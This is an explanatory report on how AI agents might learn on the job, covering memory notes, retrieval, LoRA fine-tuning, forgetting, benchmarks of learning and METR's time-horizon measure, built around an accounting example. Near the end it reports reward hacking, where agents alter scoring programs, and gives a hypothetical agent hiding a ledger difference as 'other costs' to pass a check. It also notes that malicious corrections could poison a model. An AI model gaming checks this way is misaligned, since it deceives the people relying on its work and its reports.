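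Writing these notes is hard because the model has to guess what a fresh copy of itself would not know. Developers could train this skill directly. In one proposed scheme, a model finishes a task and writes notes, and then fresh copies use the notes on further tasks. Most of these tasks resemble the first one, a few are unrelated, and occasionally one is identical. The model is rewarded according to how well the copies do, minus a penalty for long notes. The similar tasks teach the model to record useful lessons, while the unrelated ones teach it to ignore notes that don't apply. The scheme is still a rough proposal and has not been tested in experiments.

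Newer models seem to benefit more from notes even without such a scheme. Anthropic reported that file-based memory improved Claude Fable 5's play in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times more than it improved the earlier Opus 4.8's. If that carries over to office work, agents will learn more on the job even though their weights don't change.

### Searching company files

A company already has a lot of context stored in its emails, contracts and spreadsheets. Retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), lets the agent search these documents and puts only the relevant passages into its context window. Some systems search by matching keywords. Others convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and pick the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

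Retrieval takes little compute because the agent reads a few pages instead of the whole archive. The agent also gets the current version when somebody changes a document. But searching does not make the agent better at the job, because it leaves the stored state s unchanged. That state changes when a person files something new.

Searching by meaning fails when records are nearly identical. Zahn and Chana built collections of facts that differed only in a crucial value, and the top search result was right only 20 percent of the time, no better than picking at random among the similar ones. Accounting has many records like this. The company has two ledger accounts with almost the same name, and a customer's March invoice reads much like its April one. Zahn and Chana's system detected when the results were all very similar and then switched to an exact match on a label, such as an invoice number,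 which gave the right answer every time in their test.

AI systems can fail even when they have the right documents. Tablan and colleagues report that the best models succeed on their banking test about 25 percent of the time when they have to search for the rules, and only about 40 percent of the time when given the relevant documents. Search also can't find information that is private, like the dispatcher's better spreadsheet, or that nobody has written down, like what the warehouse means by "nearly done".

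### Fine-tuning on company data

Fine-tuning puts knowledge into the model's weights, so the model no longer has to look it up. A developer collects questions or assignments with good answers, and training adjusts the weights until the model produces similar answers.

Changing every weight in a large model is costly. A popular alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

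$$W' = W + BA$$

where B and A are two much narrower tables. For a W with 4,096 rows and columns, and B and A that are 16 numbers wide, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1 percent. Each company could have its own small addition, called an adapter, to the same model. Transformer likens an adapter to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are fine for small changes but would not turn it into a motorcycle repair manual.

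Dennis and colleagues used LoRA to imitate how people are thought to consolidate memories during sleep. Their agent keeps the day's conversations in its context window and trains on them overnight in three steps.

1. A larger model reads the conversations three times and extracts facts, preferences and corrected mistakes.
2. For each one, it writes 20 short practice conversations that approach the point from different angles.
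3. Training on these conversations produces an adapter, and the next morning the model starts with an empty window.

The adapted model answered 80.4 percent of the questions correctly with nothing in its context window, compared with 36.8 percent for the model that relied on repeated summaries. It scored 94.3 percent on the user's preferences, 78.2 percent on project facts, and 74.6 percent on lessons from earlier mistakes.

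This result strongly favors weights over summaries, but the comparison leaves out the strongest alternative, well-kept notes that the agent can search. The test also asked the model to recall information, which is easier than using it in a long piece of work. The researchers trained each adapter once, on all of a project's conversations together, so they did not test how thirty consecutive nights of training would affect it. Training also needs a lot of practice material. Roughly 240,000 tokens of conversation yielded about 18,000 practice conversations. At that rate, the accountant's six weeks would require 225,000 practice conversations.

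An accuracy of 78 percent on facts is far too low for accounting. An agent that relied on recall would get a supplier's bank details wrong about one time in five, when it could look them up instead.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a model thirty nights in a row could cause catastrophic forgetting. A model stores its knowledge across weights that serve many purposes. Training on new examples changes those weights to reduce errors on them, and ordinary training does nothing to preserve what the weights did before.

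Suppose a developer trains the agent heavily on late freight invoices. By the next close, it handles freight perfectly, but it has started to enter estimates for suppliers who always bill on time, or it has stopped following the finance chief's instructions about the report's format. *Latent Context Compilation* (2026) notes that writing a particular context into a model's weights often makes the model worse at following instructions in general. Both problems are hard to spot in daily work because they appear in tasks that nobody was trying to change.

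Mixing old examples in with the new ones helps reduce forgetting, and so does LoRA. A more recent approach has the model learn from its own answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher has a worked example in its context window. The student writes an answer, and training moves the student towards what the teacher would have written. Training on the student's own writing disturbs its other abilities less than training it to copy an expert's text. In their experiments, the model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones.

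Later work was less encouraging. *iSDFT* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting can increase over a series of such training rounds, so training a model on its own answers is not enough to protect it. In October, *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still described forgetting as a practical problem, with remedies that trade new learning against old abilities or need extra data and computing power. Fine-tuning a model every night for a year without anyone checking it is therefore riskier than fine-tuning it once and testing it carefully.

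### Reinforcement learning from feedback at work

Fine-tuning needs examples of good answers, but a company often has only feedback on the agent's work, such as whether a manager accepts a report or a payment goes through. Reinforcement learning can use this feedback as its scores. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed agents already receive these signals and will perform worse than they could for as long as the signals go unused.

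The most complete attempt so far, *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026), combines this with written skills. When the agent fails at something, another model studies the failure and writes a new instruction, which takes effect at once. The system also collects scored records of its work and uses them to train a LoRA adapter when a sleep schedule, an idle keyboard or a meeting in the calendar suggests that the user is away.

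The test had 934 questions spread over 44 simulated working days, and some required the agent to edit files according to rules it had to learn from feedback. The open model Kimi-K2.5 improved from 21.4 to 40.6 percent accuracy, almost matching what the stronger GPT-5.2 scored without any learning. Written skills alone raised accuracy by at most 32 percent in relative terms, which would have taken Kimi to about 28 percent. Most of the gain therefore came after the system also trained the model's weights. This counts against the view that written notes are enough, although the model still got more than half of the questions wrong.

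Fast updates to the notes can make the records used for the slower weight training out of date. Say the agent fails on Monday because it lacks a rule, and learns the rule on Tuesday. Training on Monday's failure on Wednesday would penalize the model for a mistake it no longer makes. Xia and colleagues therefore label each record with the version of the skills in use at the time and discard records from older versions. Training also has to wait until enough new records have built up, so the weights lag behind the notes by days or longer.

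In the accountant's job the wait would be far longer, because feedback is sparse and delayed. With 12 closes a year, an agent that gets 90 percent of them right would have only about one more good close a year than an agent that gets 80 percent right, and luck could easily hide the difference. Some errors come to light only when the auditors arrive months later. By then the agent has made thousands of entries, and the complaint may not show which ones caused the problem. To the employer, the agent would seem not to be improving, or to have changed a habit unrelated to the complaint.

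Feedback on parts of the work eases this. If the finance chief corrects three lines in a report, the agent gets three precise lessons instead of one rejection. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses written feedback of this kind. Its method trained a model on a set of programming problems more effectively than a fixed collection of the teacher's answers did, and it preserved more of the model's other abilities. A company could also restore the ledger as it stood at the end of March and let the agent close that month repeatedly, checking each attempt against the approved accounts. The agent would get many attempts, but only at the problems that came up in March.

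*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) goes furthest towards learning from everyday conversation. It trains an agent's weights on users' replies and corrections while they continue to use the agent. The paper warns that misleading corrections, whether mistaken or malicious, could poison the model, and that the weights may come to hold private information. A bad lesson in the weights is harder to remove than a bad note because it isn't stored as text that someone can delete. The company would have to go back to an earlier version of the model and lose the good lessons learned since.

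### Models that change while they read

With test-time training, a model learns from a text while reading it. The model trains on each stretch of the text, typically by predicting the next token, and adjusts a set of "fast weights" that it then uses to read the rest. The aim is to absorb a very long document without the heavy computation that long context windows need to keep every word available.

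Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, attaches a small memory module to a larger model. According to Transformer, the module's weights change when the input is surprising, while the main model stays fixed. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), by a team from ByteDance and Peking University, is an attempt to bring the idea to existing models. It uses part of each standard layer as fast weights, which change while the model is in use, so developers do not have to train a new model from scratch.

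Results so far come mostly from small models and artificial tests. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports that models with up to 1.3 billion weights matched earlier designs at predicting text and did better at finding information in it. When a password was hidden in a text eight times as long as any they had trained on, they found it more than 90 percent of the time. Leading models are hundreds of times larger, and finding a password is very different from learning a company's habits. Zahn and Chana found that Titans stored facts but failed to produce them on demand.

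The more basic limitation for learning a job is how long the changes last. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) describes fast weights as memory for a single sequence of text, while the main weights stay fixed. An agent built this way might learn the layout of a supplier's invoices in Tuesday's session and have to learn it again on Wednesday. Saving the fast weights overnight would preserve what the agent learned but bring back the problems of fine-tuning, including new lessons damaging old ones.

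### Which method for which knowledge

*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) sorts what an agent knows by how much it can be compressed. Rules that the agent must never break can't be compressed at all. Procedures can be reworded as long as the steps still work, preferences can be shortened or merged, and past events can be deleted. Deleting past events suits a programmer, who rarely needs to remember what changed yesterday, but it would be a mistake in accounting, where the old difference of $1,140 explains an entry every month. For the monthly close, the methods might divide up as follows.

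| Kind of knowledge | Example | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Rules without exceptions | Never use the older of the two ledger accounts | A short list that the agent reads in full every time and never summarises |
| Exact facts | The accepted difference of $1,140 | A record with its source, which the agent finds by an exact label |
| Procedures | Estimating freight from the dispatcher's spreadsheet | A written skill, which somebody tests before the agent reuses it |
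| Preferences | The finance chief's interest in travel | Notes, which the agent revises when the chief's interests change |
| Documents | Old invoices and emails | Search in the company's files |
| Skills that are hard to put into words | Sensing that an entry looks odd | Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, given enough examples |

Most of what the accountant learned in six weeks falls in the first five rows, which don't require changing the model's weights. The last row matters more for a video editor or an accountant with twenty years of experience. It is also the row for which a single company is least likely to have enough examples.

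Products in late 2026 concentrate on the same five rows. According to the *Continual Learning Exam*, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex both rely on memory and skills, within a framework that the developers set up in advance. The agent has some freedom to choose what it keeps and when to reuse it. Dennis and colleagues observe that assistants on the market almost never change the weights for individual users. Companies can pay to change them. Google, for example, lets business customers adapt its Gemini models with LoRA, but someone has to prepare the training examples and check what the model has forgotten.

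## How to test whether a system improves with experience

An agent's notes or new weights are useful only if they improve its later work, and a high score doesn't show that they do. An agent that gets 90 percent of June's entries right may have learned from April and May, or it may have been that good on its first day. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models play the same 20 text games several times each. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the highest scores, but Qwen 3.8 Max, which ranked fourth by best score, improved the most between its first and last attempts.

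Scores can also rise without any learning, because the later tasks may be easier or the AI company may have updated the model partway through. And scores can fall even when a system is learning. Xia and colleagues tested their system on MetaClaw-Bench, a set of simulated workdays. In its 30-day part, the tasks get harder every day, and scores were often above 50 percent in the first ten days but mostly below 30 percent in the last six, even for the agents that were learning. The researchers could see the learning only by comparing those agents with the same models running without it, which did much worse in the middle of the month.

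A proper test runs the same model twice on the same later tasks, once with its earlier experience and once without. Both runs use the same tools, instructions, file access, time and number of attempts. A hard task is equally hard in both runs, so any consistent difference comes from experience. The tester also has to check that the agent can still do what it could do before it gained that experience.

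### Gain, transfer and forgetting

Gain is the difference that experience makes to the score on the same tasks. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, write it as

$$g = r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}}$$

where r is the score. Suppose that in June the agent with its notes gets 32 of 40 entries right and a fresh copy gets 24. The gain is 8 entries, or 20 percentage points. An agent that starts near the top has little room to gain, so they also divide by the room that was left:

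$$\hat{g} = \frac{r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{without}}}$$

The fresh copy missed 16 entries, so the experienced agent captured 8/16, or 50 percent, of the possible improvement.

Transfer is gain on cases that differ from the ones the agent learned from. Suppose the accountant has corrected the agent's handling of late freight invoices, and the test is ten late invoices from a cleaning company. If the experienced agent gets seven right and a fresh copy gets four, transfer is 30 percentage points. Transfer can also be negative. For example, an agent that applies the freight company's three-week delay to every supplier might get only two right, a transfer of minus 20 points.

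Forgetting is the loss of an ability the agent had earlier. If it correctly matched 19 of 20 bank lines in January but only 16 of 20 equally difficult lines in June, forgetting has lowered its accuracy by 15 percentage points. An agent with frozen weights can still forget, because its notes can lose rules. The order of tasks can also matter, so *PATH-Bench* (2026) gives agents controlled sequences of tasks before measuring transfer and forgetting.

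### The Continual Learning Exam

The *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, resembles office work more than most tests of learning do. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 sequences, which cover 89 roles in fields such as finance, law and healthcare. Each sequence has five levels, each a new assignment in the same role. In one sequence, the agent works for a team whose chip contains an old processor design. The agent lists what has changed in the newest version, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, reviews the security of the result and writes a notice for customers.

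The agent must pass each level to unlock the next. It works with real files and with simulated versions of 19 applications, such as email and Slack. Another AI agent marks the work against a checklist that the professionals wrote, which has 27 items on average, and the agent fails if it misses a single item. Later levels can draw on earlier data, the user's preferences, professional rules, ways of using the tools, and strategies that worked before.

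Each of 17 combinations of model and harness took the whole exam twice. In the first run, the agent could submit once per level. In the second, if an agent failed, it learned which part of the checklist it had fallen short on and could submit a revised version. The table shows five of the combinations.

| Harness and model | Levels cleared, one submission | Levels cleared, feedback and one revision | Full sequences finished, with revision |
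|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 23.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | 19.2% |
| Hermes-Agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3% | 33.7% | 15.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | 17.5% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

Feedback and revision raised the score of 16 of the 17 combinations, with a median gain of 5.3 percentage points. The best combination, Claude Code with Opus 5, finished 28 of the 120 sequences. The exam did not include Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, so agents can probably do better now.

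The 47.7 percent also understates how well the agent did on the levels it reached, because a failure ends the sequence and all the remaining levels count as failed. With revision, Opus 5 reached 378 levels and passed 286 of them, or 76 percent.

Neither figure measures learning, though, because a more capable model would clear more levels even with no memory. The agents' weights were frozen, so they could learn only through their notes and skills. They kept these in both runs, and no agent took the exam without them.

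The 5.3-point gain has a different problem, because a second attempt also helps an agent with no memory. Suppose such an agent passes 60 percent of the levels it reaches. Since one failure ends a sequence, it clears 27.7 percent of all levels. If feedback lets it pass one in eight of the levels it first failed, it passes 65 percent of the levels it reaches and clears 32.8 percent of the total. It gains 5.2 points without learning anything it could use later.

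Some of the results look like learning. Sonnet 5's improvement between the two runs grew from 9.2 points at the first level to 16.7 at the fourth, as it would if lessons accumulated. But small improvements at each level could also produce this growth by compounding. In the second run, the median pass rate among agents that reached a level rose from 55 percent at the second level to 80 percent at the fifth, although the later checklists are longer. The paper warns against reading much into this rise, since only the sequences that suited the agent get as far as the fifth level.

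The paper proposes, but did not run, a better comparison that resets the harness's knowledge before each sequence and keeps everything else the same. This would show whether an agent carries lessons from one role to another. An employer cares more about learning within a role. To measure that, researchers could start a fresh agent at level four, give it the earlier files, and compare its results with those of an agent that had worked its way up. The exam's software already allows such a start.

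### Agents with and without their experience

Smaller tests include the comparison that the exam lacks. *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses mystery stories. The agent reads an incomplete story and asks up to 20 questions of another model, which has the explanation and gives very short answers. A grader then awards up to 70 points for the agent's explanation and up to 30 for using few questions. Each agent was tested both with no earlier stories to draw on and after six other stories whose solutions and results it could still see.

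Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 24.5 points without experience and 37.1 with it, a gain of 12.6. The 95 percent interval for the gain was 7.4 to 20 points, and Qwen was the only one of five models whose interval excluded zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest final score, 44.4, but gained only 2.8 points. Kimi K2 Thinking lost 3.8 points. Because the test uses only seven underlying stories, it can miss smaller effects.

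On the six practice stories, the agents also got hints, which were the opening questions and answers from a good solution. The hints shrank from a complete dialogue to two exchanges. Qwen averaged 50 points more with hints than without them, so most of its advantage depended on the hints. All five models scored between 36 and 52 points lower without hints. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a complete dialogue gives away most of the answer, but the models still learned far less from six worked examples than a manager would hope.

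In a second experiment by the same team, seven models saw one example of a mathematical computation and then had to do it with new inputs. When the example came with an explanation and code, Qwen solved 94 percent of the new cases. When it came with only the right answer, Qwen solved 6 percent. The difference was at least 32 percentage points for every model. Much of the gain came from the supplied code, so the effect may be smaller in accounting. Still, an agent probably won't learn much from a finance chief who sends back corrected figures without giving reasons.

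Asawa and colleagues measured how much systems improve with experience in six kinds of work, including programming, sales forecasting and disease forecasting. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database in which some prices are in cents and others in dollars. Halfway through, the table names change. An agent that learns well needs fewer searches as it goes along and notices when its old knowledge no longer applies.

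The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a full record of its earlier work in the context window, captured 25.4 percent of the possible improvement. The same model captured 18.2 percent when it kept notes instead. Agents often held on to an early mistaken belief even after feedback had contradicted it. GPT-5.4 with full records had almost no advantage on the first task after the environment changed, so nearly all of its gain came from repeating tasks in the same setting. An agent like that might get better at closing a company's books but lose most of that gain when the company replaced its accounting software.

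These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may learn better. Other researchers have since used similar designs. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) compares agents that do 100 related subtasks in sequence with agents that do each one independently. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) measures how earlier work affects later machine-learning research.

### Learning across simulated workdays

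A job also involves several kinds of work in a day, interruptions, and colleagues who hold information the worker needs. Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent's First Day*, built Trainee-Bench to simulate these conditions. The agent plays an intern who attends meetings, audits transactions and has to find missing information in files or by asking people. In each of 50 scenarios, the agent worked for a day, received feedback on each step it had missed, and wrote down lessons. On the second day, it did the same kinds of tasks with different details.

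On the second day, the share of steps the agent completed fell from 42 to 36 percent with GPT-4o and from 36 to 33 percent with DeepSeek-R1. Easy tasks accounted for the drop, while results on hard tasks improved by 3 or 4 points. The researchers found that a lesson usually concerned the step that had failed on the first day, but the agent often failed at a different step on the second. On easy tasks it had made few mistakes to learn from, and the few lessons it wrote could mislead it.

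Both models are old, from 2024 and early 2025. Fu and colleagues also compared the second day with the first rather than with a fresh agent on the second day, so differences between the two days' tasks may explain part of the drop. A separate result, in which hints from a person raised GPT-4o's score on a set of hard tasks from 24 to 83 percent, is harder to dismiss. The model could do most of the work once someone told it what it had failed to find out.

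Results on MetaClaw-Bench are more hopeful. Its second part covers 14 workdays, each with 11 tasks that involve editing files according to rules about things like date formats. Kimi-K2.5, learning through both written skills and updates to its weights, passed about one task a day on the first four days. It passed three or four a day on days 5 to 8, then six or seven, and all 11 on days 12 and 14. Without any learning, the same model averaged two a day.

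The rules came up repeatedly, which makes them easier to learn than most of what the accountant must learn. In the harder 30-day part, Kimi passed 2 percent of its file tasks with or without written skills. Training the weights as well raised this to 16.5 percent. The training also made Kimi slightly worse at multiple-choice questions, a loss that a test of file editing alone would have missed. Xia and colleagues wrote all these workdays themselves and caution that the size of the gains may not carry over to real use.

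Over longer periods, how the results change can be more informative than the final figure. Cheng and colleagues had agents run a simulated vending-machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers. In a version without unusual incidents, GPT-5.4's earnings rose from $5.69 a day in the first 90 days to $7.67 in the last 90. Kimi K2.6's earnings fell from $5.89 to $2.86 because it waited more and restocked less. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro finished the year with a profit of $495, averaged across its runs, but its running profit over the year averaged minus $10. It kept buying products that did not fit the machine until, in three of its five runs, it found a workable way to stock it. In the other two, it went bankrupt.

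GPT-5.4's income may have risen because the model learned, or only because it had more cash and stock by the end. The experiment cannot show which, because every agent that ran the later months had also run the earlier ones. The agents also used at most eight summaries of recent events for each decision, so they could remember very little of the year.

### Agents and people on the same games

Li and colleagues tested college students on the same games as the models, with 21 to 30 students for each game. The rules are hidden and often go against common sense, so players have to learn from what happens. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Each player had five attempts at a game, or ten if it was hard. In the table, improvement is the average score in the last few attempts minus the average in the first few, using a fixed scale for each game.

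| Player | Best score | Improvement | Average rise per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 23.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 23.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 25.2 | 6.3 |
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 21.6 | 7.3 |
| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 17.1 | 4.6 |

The improvement depended on memory. In a simpler setup, Claude Opus 5 improved by 11.4 points when it could see full records of its earlier attempts and got 5.1 points worse when it could not.

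The best agents improved about as much as the best students, which is evidence against the view that AI systems cannot learn from experience. The comparison favours people, since it uses the strongest students in each game. But a game gives a score after every attempt and lets the player start again at once, unlike a monthly accounting close.

After a bad attempt, the top three students set a new personal best on the next one 33 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the agents. The agents more often repeated a strategy that had partly worked. Some models also transferred what they learned much better than others. When the characters and layouts changed between attempts but the rules did not, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of improvement fell from 4.9 to 2.2 points per attempt, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.1 to 3.5.

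### A six-week trial for the accountant's job

All of these experiments took place in games, puzzles or simulated work. None followed an agent over several weeks in a real company, so an employer who wants to know whether an agent would learn a particular job has to run a trial.

One or two monthly closes are too few to show a trend, so the company should also test the agent on past months, using restored ledgers and the approved accounts. The agent must not be able to find those accounts, or later emails about them, in the company's files.

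The trial needs two copies of the agent with the same model version, harness, instructions and access to files. During the week, the learning copy works on current entries and on entries from an old month. The accountant corrects its work and explains the corrections, and the copy keeps whatever it learns. The control copy goes back to its first-day state before every test. Neither copy should get a model update during the six weeks.

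Every Friday, both copies process the same 80 entries from months that neither has seen. Forty depend on company context, such as recognising a customer that pays under its parent company's name. These should cover at least ten different lessons, since 40 late freight invoices would test only one. Another 20 depend on lessons from the first week, and the last 20 are ordinary accounting that any qualified person could do. The learning copy saves nothing from the test, and the marker does not know which copy did the work. To test whether the agent drops an old rule when it changes, the finance chief changes one in week four, for instance by raising the threshold for explaining travel from $3,000 to $5,000.

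Each week the company records:

- both copies' scores on the three groups of entries
- how often the learning copy repeats a mistake that the accountant has already corrected
- how many minutes the accountant spends on corrections and questions
- a dated copy of the agent's notes.

Invented results like these would count as learning:

| Friday test | Week 1 | Week 3 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company context, learning copy | 23 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
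| Company context, control copy | 22 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| First-week lessons, learning copy | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Ordinary accounting, learning copy | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Ordinary accounting, control copy | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

By week six the gain is 25 points, or 56 percent of the possible improvement, and the agent has not lost its earlier lessons or its general skill. With 40 entries, luck can easily move one week's gain by 10 points up or down, so the company should look at the last three weeks together. The accountant should also spend less time on corrections, and repeated mistakes should become rare.

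If both copies improve, the tests have probably become easier. If the learning copy does better only with suppliers that the accountant has already corrected it on, it has memorised those cases without learning to apply the lesson to others. A gain that appears in week two and then stays flat suggests that the agent learned only the easy facts. Such an agent could still be a useful assistant, but a new accountant would keep improving.

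It is worth running a third copy that learns nothing but gets a two-page guide to the job, which the accountant writes in an afternoon. If this copy does as well as the one that spent six weeks learning, the company needs a good handover document more than continual learning.

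## How long a task agents can finish

An agent that learns well could still go wrong partway through a long task. The Friday tests in the accountant's trial use single entries that each take a few minutes, but a real close takes days, and a mistake on the first day can spoil everything built on it. The best-known measure of how long a task an agent can finish is the time horizon. METR, the evaluator whose findings helped to change Patel's forecast, introduced it in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50 percent.

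### How METR works out a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which has four steps.

1. METR pays skilled people to do each task as fast as they can, with generally the same instructions and tools as the agent will have. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt. Times of two and eight hours give four hours, where an ordinary average would give five.
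2. The agent attempts every task six to eight times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the length of the task.
4. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon is the length at which it crosses 80.

The curve is a logistic one, which starts near 100 percent for very short tasks and slopes down towards zero for very long ones. METR gives a formula that simplifies to

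$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, has a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours, and a β of 0.6 roughly fits METR's results for it. On a four-hour task, t/h is one third, and the formula gives a predicted success rate of 66 percent. The 80 percent horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours, so raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent shortens the agent's horizon to about a tenth.

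An employer might want 99 percent reliability, and at that level the formula gives a horizon of about 20 seconds. That figure is too uncertain to take literally. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the answer completely. But the figure does show that an employer who needs reliable work can learn little from a 50 percent horizon.

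### What the number does not mean

According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people often share METR's graph of rising horizons as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that interpretation and several others.

The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how hard a task is for a person, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent can also run for a long time without having a long horizon. The agents that managed a simulated vending-machine business for a year, for example, made a long series of fairly small decisions.

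An agent that completes about half the tasks near its horizon may still succeed or fail consistently on particular ones. METR looked at how GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Employers would much prefer this to random failure, because they can learn which work to keep away from the agent.

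Separate pieces of work also don't combine into one long task. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Suppose a monthly close takes the accountant 60 hours, including 35 spent matching 3,000 bank lines. By METR's measure, the matching is a very short task, repeated. The horizon matters for the other 25 hours, where a wrong freight estimate changes the budget comparison and then the explanation to the finance chief.

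Finally, a time horizon doesn't measure how much of a job an agent can do. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, have clear criteria for success, and don't require waiting for other people to reply. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

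### From five minutes to sixteen hours

The length of the tasks agents can finish has grown very fast. The estimates below come from METR, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and, for the last row, The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
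| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version, March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The horizon of the best models, meaning how long a task they can finish, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR estimated in January 2026 that it had doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

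The intervals widen because the test had too few tasks long enough to challenge the models. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and none would take more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks above eight hours at least some of the time. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success curve crosses 50 percent is near or beyond the longest length tested. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

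At that range, small choices in the analysis can change the estimate substantially. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to a little over seven. METR also recalculated the horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This lowered the horizon to nine hours, even though the model's record was better, because removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length.

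Cheating can change the figure even more. Agents sometimes pass a task by breaking its rules, for example by altering the program that scores it, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for such runs and rescores them. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated horizon was about 11 hours (a day and a half of work) if rule-breaking runs counted as failures and over 270 hours (nearly seven weeks of work) if they counted as successes. At the slope used above, a model with an 11-hour horizon would pass 41 percent of 20-hour tasks, and one with a 270-hour horizon would pass 83 percent. The scoring of runs on the test's longest tasks can make this much difference, even though nobody has given the model a task anywhere near 270 hours long.

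The lower figure is the relevant one for an employer. An accounting agent could make the ledger agree with the bank statement by entering the unexplained difference as "other costs", and the entry would pass a check that only compares the two totals.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added some tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

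That is at the optimistic end of what METR's staff expected. In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March, after Opus 4.6, she thought that forecast was much too low.

In the debate over learning, Greenblatt argued in mid-2025 that a lack of learning could hardly be what held programming agents back, because they couldn't yet match a person given three hours. That premise no longer holds for software tasks with a clear test of success, where agents now do work that takes a skilled newcomer days. When agents still fail at programming inside a company, missing context and poor judgement are now likelier explanations than an inability to handle long tasks.

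"A working week" is still a rough figure, because most of the human times in the new set are estimates. In METR's earlier work, where tasks had both an estimate and real timings, 80 percent of the estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed as 40 hours might take 10.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with such uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons themselves are less certain than their rate of growth. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's time and another's would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 40-hour horizon as low as 17 hours or as high as 92.

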